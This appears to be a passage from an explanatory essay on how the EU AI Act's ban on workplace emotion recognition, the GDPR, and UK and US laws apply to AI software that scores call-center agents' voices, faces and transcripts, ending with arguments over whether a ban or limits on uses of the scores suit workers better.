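Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans selling, putting into service or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and both vendors and employers can break it. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the 2021 proposal for the Act didn't include this ban, and the European Parliament called for one in its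 2023 amendments.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are the fullest official interpretation of the ban, but they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means.

The Commission reads "emotion" broadly, so a vendor can't escape the ban by claiming that its software detects an angry attitude instead of anger. Without this reading, a vendor could argue that "angry" describes only how an agent sounds, because most emotion software learns from listeners' judgments. But physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions. Obvious expressions, such as a smile, a frown or a raised voice, don't count either, unless the software uses them to infer an emotion.

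The ban excludes fatigue, so a European employer that copied MetLife's coffee-cup prompt might argue that the software only detects tiredness. The argument would probably fail if the software labeled the same flat voice "unenthusiastic." Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, enforces the ban there. Its *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner* (2025) gives the example of a company that breaks the law by analyzing voices and faces in meetings to find employees with low enthusiasm. The agency counts a high pulse as a physical state but acknowledges that physical states and emotions are often closely connected.

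The Commission also limits the ban to software that uses biometric data, a term that Article 5(1)(f) doesn't use. It takes this limit from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system" to keep the rules consistent. Biometric data here includes information about a person's face, voice, posture, heartbeat or typing rhythm, whether or not it could identify them, but not written text. A court could read the ban literally and extend it to software that analyzes text, but the Danish agency accepts the Commission's narrower reading.

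"Workplace" includes shops, cars and video calls, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. An employer therefore can't score applicants' emotions from their faces in recorded interviews. A school can't read pupils' moods from their faces either, so it can't lawfully average those moods to judge a teacher.

The medical and safety exception is narrow. An employer may use emotion recognition to assist an autistic employee, or to detect dangerous stress in someone operating heavy machinery, but it can't reuse the machine operator's readings to assess performance. Preventing theft or fraud doesn't count as a safety purpose, nor does general wellbeing monitoring count as a medical one, even if it's meant to detect burnout or depression. The Chinese company that filmed its office staff for 30 months would have had trouble defending its program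 in Europe under this exception.

### Four ways to score a call

Suppose the insulted agent works in the EU, and her employer is choosing between four products.

| What the software does | Whether the ban covers it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the agent's voice for anger or warmth | Yes | It infers a worker's emotion from biometric data |
| Scores a transcript of the agent's words for sentiment | Probably not | The European Commission doesn't treat text as biometric data |
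| Counts the agent's smiles on video calls | No, if it only counts them | A smile is an expression, not an emotion |
| Scores only the customer's voice | No | The ban protects workers and students, not customers |

Voice scoring is the clearest case because the European Commission describes a nearly identical example, a call center that uses webcams and voice recognition to track employees' anger. The Commission allows such software only for personal training, and only if the results don't reach human resources, influence assessment or promotion, or otherwise affect the working relationship. A warning that only the agent sees might qualify, but sending her supervisor a weekly count of her warnings probably wouldn't.

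Even the private warning carries some legal risk. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the allowance for training is not in the Act. The article describes a hypothetical sales team whose employer uses emotion software to analyze calls for training but ranks everyone on a monthly leaderboard. If an employee with low sales loses commission and later sues, the employer may struggle to prove that the software played no part in how managers treated her.

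The ban probably doesn't apply to software that scores call transcripts, because once speech has been turned into text, the sentiment score depends only on the words. This is less certain than the Commission's position on text suggests. The Commission's example is software that assesses the tone of an article, whereas a call transcript begins as a voice. The Danish agency also lists a person's use of language among biometric data, though it excludes written content. If the ban doesn't apply, an employer could cut an agent's bonus for saying "There is nothing we can do," but not because software classified her voice as angry. The ban would cover a product that combines her words with her tone of voice.

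The ban leaves employers free to enforce a good deal of surface acting, because software may count smiles as long as it doesn't infer emotions from them. In the Commission's example, a television broadcaster may track how often its presenters smile at the camera. The software becomes emotion recognition if it infers that a presenter is happy, or that an employee who isn't smiling is angry at customers. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Electronic Privacy Information Center warned the Dutch data protection authority that vendors might exploit this distinction. An employer could require 30 smiles an hour and deduct pay for each one missed without inferring how anyone feels.

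The ban allows companies to analyze a customer's voice, for example to help agents cope with angry callers. Since August 2, 2026, companies that do this have had to tell customers about it. An employer could also use the customer's anger to grade the agent, because the software would be inferring only the customer's emotion. But the employer would need to keep the agent's voice out of the analysis, and could break the law by accident if the software separates speakers badly.

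Another part of the Act covers these indirect scores. It classes AI that employers use to select applicants or evaluate workers as "high-risk," which brings requirements such as human oversight and documentation. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law firm lists no changes to the emotion ban. The omnibus also bans AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, and these bans apply from December 2, 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

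An EU directive gives broader protection to platform workers, such as couriers and drivers who get jobs through an app. It bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems to process any personal data, including text, about workers' emotional or psychological state. A courier's written messages to customers would have more protection from emotion scoring than a call-center agent's apology. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law.

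### Fines and inspections

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller businesses, it is the lower of the two, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). A large company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €70 million, and a small one with €10 million up to €700,000. National authorities can also order a company to correct or withdraw a system, generally within 15 working days.

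Enforcement has been slow to start. The ban applied from February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it didn't apply until August 2, 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states. Member states were still designating their authorities when the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) came out in May. Most of the states at a consultation meeting saw no need to change the list of banned practices, but they had almost no experience of applying it.

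Vendors may have taken advantage of the delay. Scott (2026), in *EU AI Act Shock*, complains about "agent wellbeing" dashboards that read emotion from voices and show emoji faces beside agents' names. The article is a trade-press polemic and doesn't establish how many European employers bought such products.

Denmark has moved faster than most countries. Its digital agency announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, in industries including telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Telemarketers could plausibly be using voice scoring, but the inspections may have concerned other practices, because the agency also enforces the bans on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens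 artikel 5*). No authority appears to have fined an employer under the emotion ban so far.

### The Budapest Bank case

European regulators could act against emotion scoring before the AI Act existed. In February 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, then roughly €700,000, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

The bank ran software on recordings of its customer service calls to detect keywords and signs of emotion. It used the results to decide which dissatisfied customers to call back first and to monitor the quality of its staff's work. Callers knew the bank was recording them, but it didn't tell them that software was analyzing their emotions.

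The bank argued that it had a legitimate interest in keeping customers and improving its service. The GDPR allows companies to process personal data on that basis, but only if they weigh their interest against the rights of the people affected. The authority found that the bank hadn't done this properly and hadn't given people an effective way to object. The bank's own assessment had recognized that the analysis was high-risk. The authority ordered the bank to stop analyzing emotions in the calls.

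Budapest Bank's treatment of its customers wouldn't break the AI Act's workplace ban, but it was still illegal under the GDPR. The GDPR also covers transcripts and smile counts when they relate to an identifiable worker. An employer that uses a gap in the ban therefore has to explain its monitoring, justify it and collect no more data than it needs. But those requirements are much less predictable than a ban, because an employer may honestly believe that its reasons outweigh a worker's privacy, and a regulator may later disagree.

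### Britain

The AI Act doesn't protect agents who work in Britain for British customers. Pannini and Benassi explain that the UK relies on general principles that each regulator applies in its own sector. The Co-op adviser whose employer grades every call can't cite a British law against emotion recognition at work.

She does have rights under the UK's version of the GDPR. Her employer has to tell her about the monitoring, have a lawful basis for it and assess the risks if they are likely to be high. Asking her to consent usually isn't enough, because employees may feel unable to refuse. In 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, warned companies about emotion analysis and said the technology might never work.

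The ICO has also acted against biometric monitoring. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centers, to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scanning to record the attendance of more than 2,000 workers. It said the company hadn't shown why it needed these methods when it could have used ID cards, and that workers had no clear way to opt out. The case concerned identification, which has extra legal protection that emotion scoring may lack. But an employer that scores every agent's tone would face the same question of whether a less intrusive method, such as listening to a sample of calls, would be enough.

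The Equality Act 2010 may help workers whom the software misreads. An autistic agent with an even voice could ask her employer to exempt her from a tone target as a reasonable adjustment. An agent who loses points because of a foreign accent might claim indirect racial discrimination, but she would probably need to show that the software puts people like her at a disadvantage. Only her employer or the vendor is likely to have the scores that would prove it.

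British law also gives people the right to contest significant decisions based solely on automated processing. If software cut an agent's pay by itself, she could ask for a person to review the decision. The right is harder to use when a manager approves every cut, though a manager who approves them all without looking isn't meaningfully involved.

### The United States

The United States has no federal ban like the EU's. American employers can generally require cheerfulness and monitor calls for business purposes, though some states require callers' consent to recording. Workers who object to emotion scoring have to rely on state laws or general anti-discrimination laws.

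| Law and year it took effect | What it requires | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) | Written consent before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry | Measuring tone may not involve a voiceprint |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act (2020) | Notice, an explanation and consent before AI analyzes a recorded interview | Protects applicants only |
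| Maryland law on facial recognition in interviews (2020) | A signed waiver before software creates a facial template | Doesn't cover voices |
| New York electronic monitoring law (2022) | Written notice to new employees | Doesn't restrict what employers do with the data |
| New York City Local Law 144 (2023) | A yearly bias audit of automated tools for hiring and promotion | Audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, not disability |
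| California civil rights regulations on automated decisions (2025) | Compliance with discrimination law, possibly including accommodations when software analyzes faces or voices | Don't ban the analysis |
| Illinois amendment on AI in employment (2026) | Notice of AI use and no discriminatory effects | Doesn't single out emotion |

The Illinois biometric law poses the greatest legal risk to companies because individuals can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2024 a federal judge let most of a lawsuit over HireVue's earlier facial scans proceed. Voice scoring is harder to challenge because a voiceprint usually means a pattern that can identify a speaker, and a program that measures only pitch and loudness might not create one. A program that matches each voice to a named agent before scoring it would be easier to challenge.

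The Americans with Disabilities Act, a federal law from 1990, bars covered employers from using a test that tends to screen out disabled people unless the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. It also requires them to make reasonable accommodations. An employer could probably show that a call-center agent needs to be understood and to treat callers politely, but it would have more trouble showing that she needs the pitch variation that a particular product associates with warmth.

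These cases can be hard to prove because applicants usually can't tell which features an employer has turned on, and may not even know whether software scored them. In a March 2025 complaint from Colorado, the American Civil Liberties Union alleged that Intuit, a software company, had denied a promotion to a deaf Indigenous woman after an automated HireVue interview. The feedback had advised her to practice active listening. HireVue replied that the complaint was without merit and that Intuit hadn't used its AI assessment.

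Some American lawmakers have tried to go further. AB 1221, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have barred employers from using surveillance tools that include emotion recognition, but the legislature didn't pass it that year. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed another bill, SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people.

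Unions can also negotiate limits. In 1997 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labor law, held that a company had to bargain with its union before installing hidden cameras, and scoring software raises similar issues. A contract could let agents see their scores, require a person to review disputed calls and prevent managers from using scores to discipline agents. It could also cover transcripts and smile counts, which the EU ban leaves out. But only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. In the EU, the AI Act explicitly allows collective agreements that protect workers better than the Act does.

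### Whether accurate software would weaken the case for a ban

The AI Act's preamble gives three main reasons for distrusting emotion recognition: the science is weak, the technology intrudes on privacy and other rights, and workers have less power than employers. Only the first depends on how well the software works now.

The evidence that scores match workers' feelings is weak, which is a good reason not to cut anyone's pay based on the scores. It is a less convincing reason for a permanent ban, because the software may improve. The objection is also weaker when the software judges displays rather than feelings. If a program could reliably predict whether callers would find an agent rude, it would measure something her employer has a legitimate reason to care about, even if it revealed nothing about her mood.

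A worker who needs her job couldn't refuse an accurate emotion detector any more easily than an inaccurate one, and the accurate one would give her employer more leverage. For example, a manager who knew she was afraid of losing her job could offer her a smaller raise. But the same power imbalance exists when employers count keystrokes or time bathroom breaks, and the AI Act doesn't ban either. Unequal power is therefore a better argument for protecting workers from monitoring in general than for a special rule about emotion.

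Perfect software would strengthen the privacy argument, because it would expose the anger that the insulted agent can now hide by surface acting. Her employer could then penalize her for being angry during a call that the customer thought was friendly. To protect her bonus, she would have to stop feeling angry, so a rule about what she displays would become a rule about what she feels. Hochschild worried about employers encouraging this kind of deep acting through training, and accurate software would let them require it.

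More accurate software would remove only some of the discrimination. It might stop misclassifying a foreign accent as hostility, but it would also get better at detecting grief or depression. An employer that paid people for feeling cheerful would then pay grieving or depressed workers less because the software had assessed them correctly.

The best argument for regulated use is that some workers could benefit from knowing what the software detects. If software can tell that a crane operator is dangerously distressed, ignoring that could kill someone, which is why the EU has a safety exception. A new call-center agent might also want to know that she sounds irritated when she is only nervous. Human supervisors have always judged agents' tone, often inconsistently, and a ban on software doesn't stop them. Researchers can test a program on thousands of calls to see whether it treats accents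 differently, which is much harder with a supervisor.

The EU's rules don't separate helpful from harmful uses very well. The ban stops an employer from offering voice analysis to detect burnout, even to agents who ask for it, but not from cutting their pay when software counts too few smiles. A law could instead forbid employers to base pay, discipline or hiring on any automated score of emotional display, whether it came from a voice, a face or a transcript. Agents could then still use a private coaching tool.

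A restriction on the consequences of emotion scores is hard to enforce. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a product labels voices "angry," but can't easily discover why a manager gave someone the worst shifts. The restriction would therefore work only if managers never saw individual scores, and agents would still have to trust that nobody had given managers access. Banning the software avoids that problem, but also removes the coaching and burnout detection that some workers might want.
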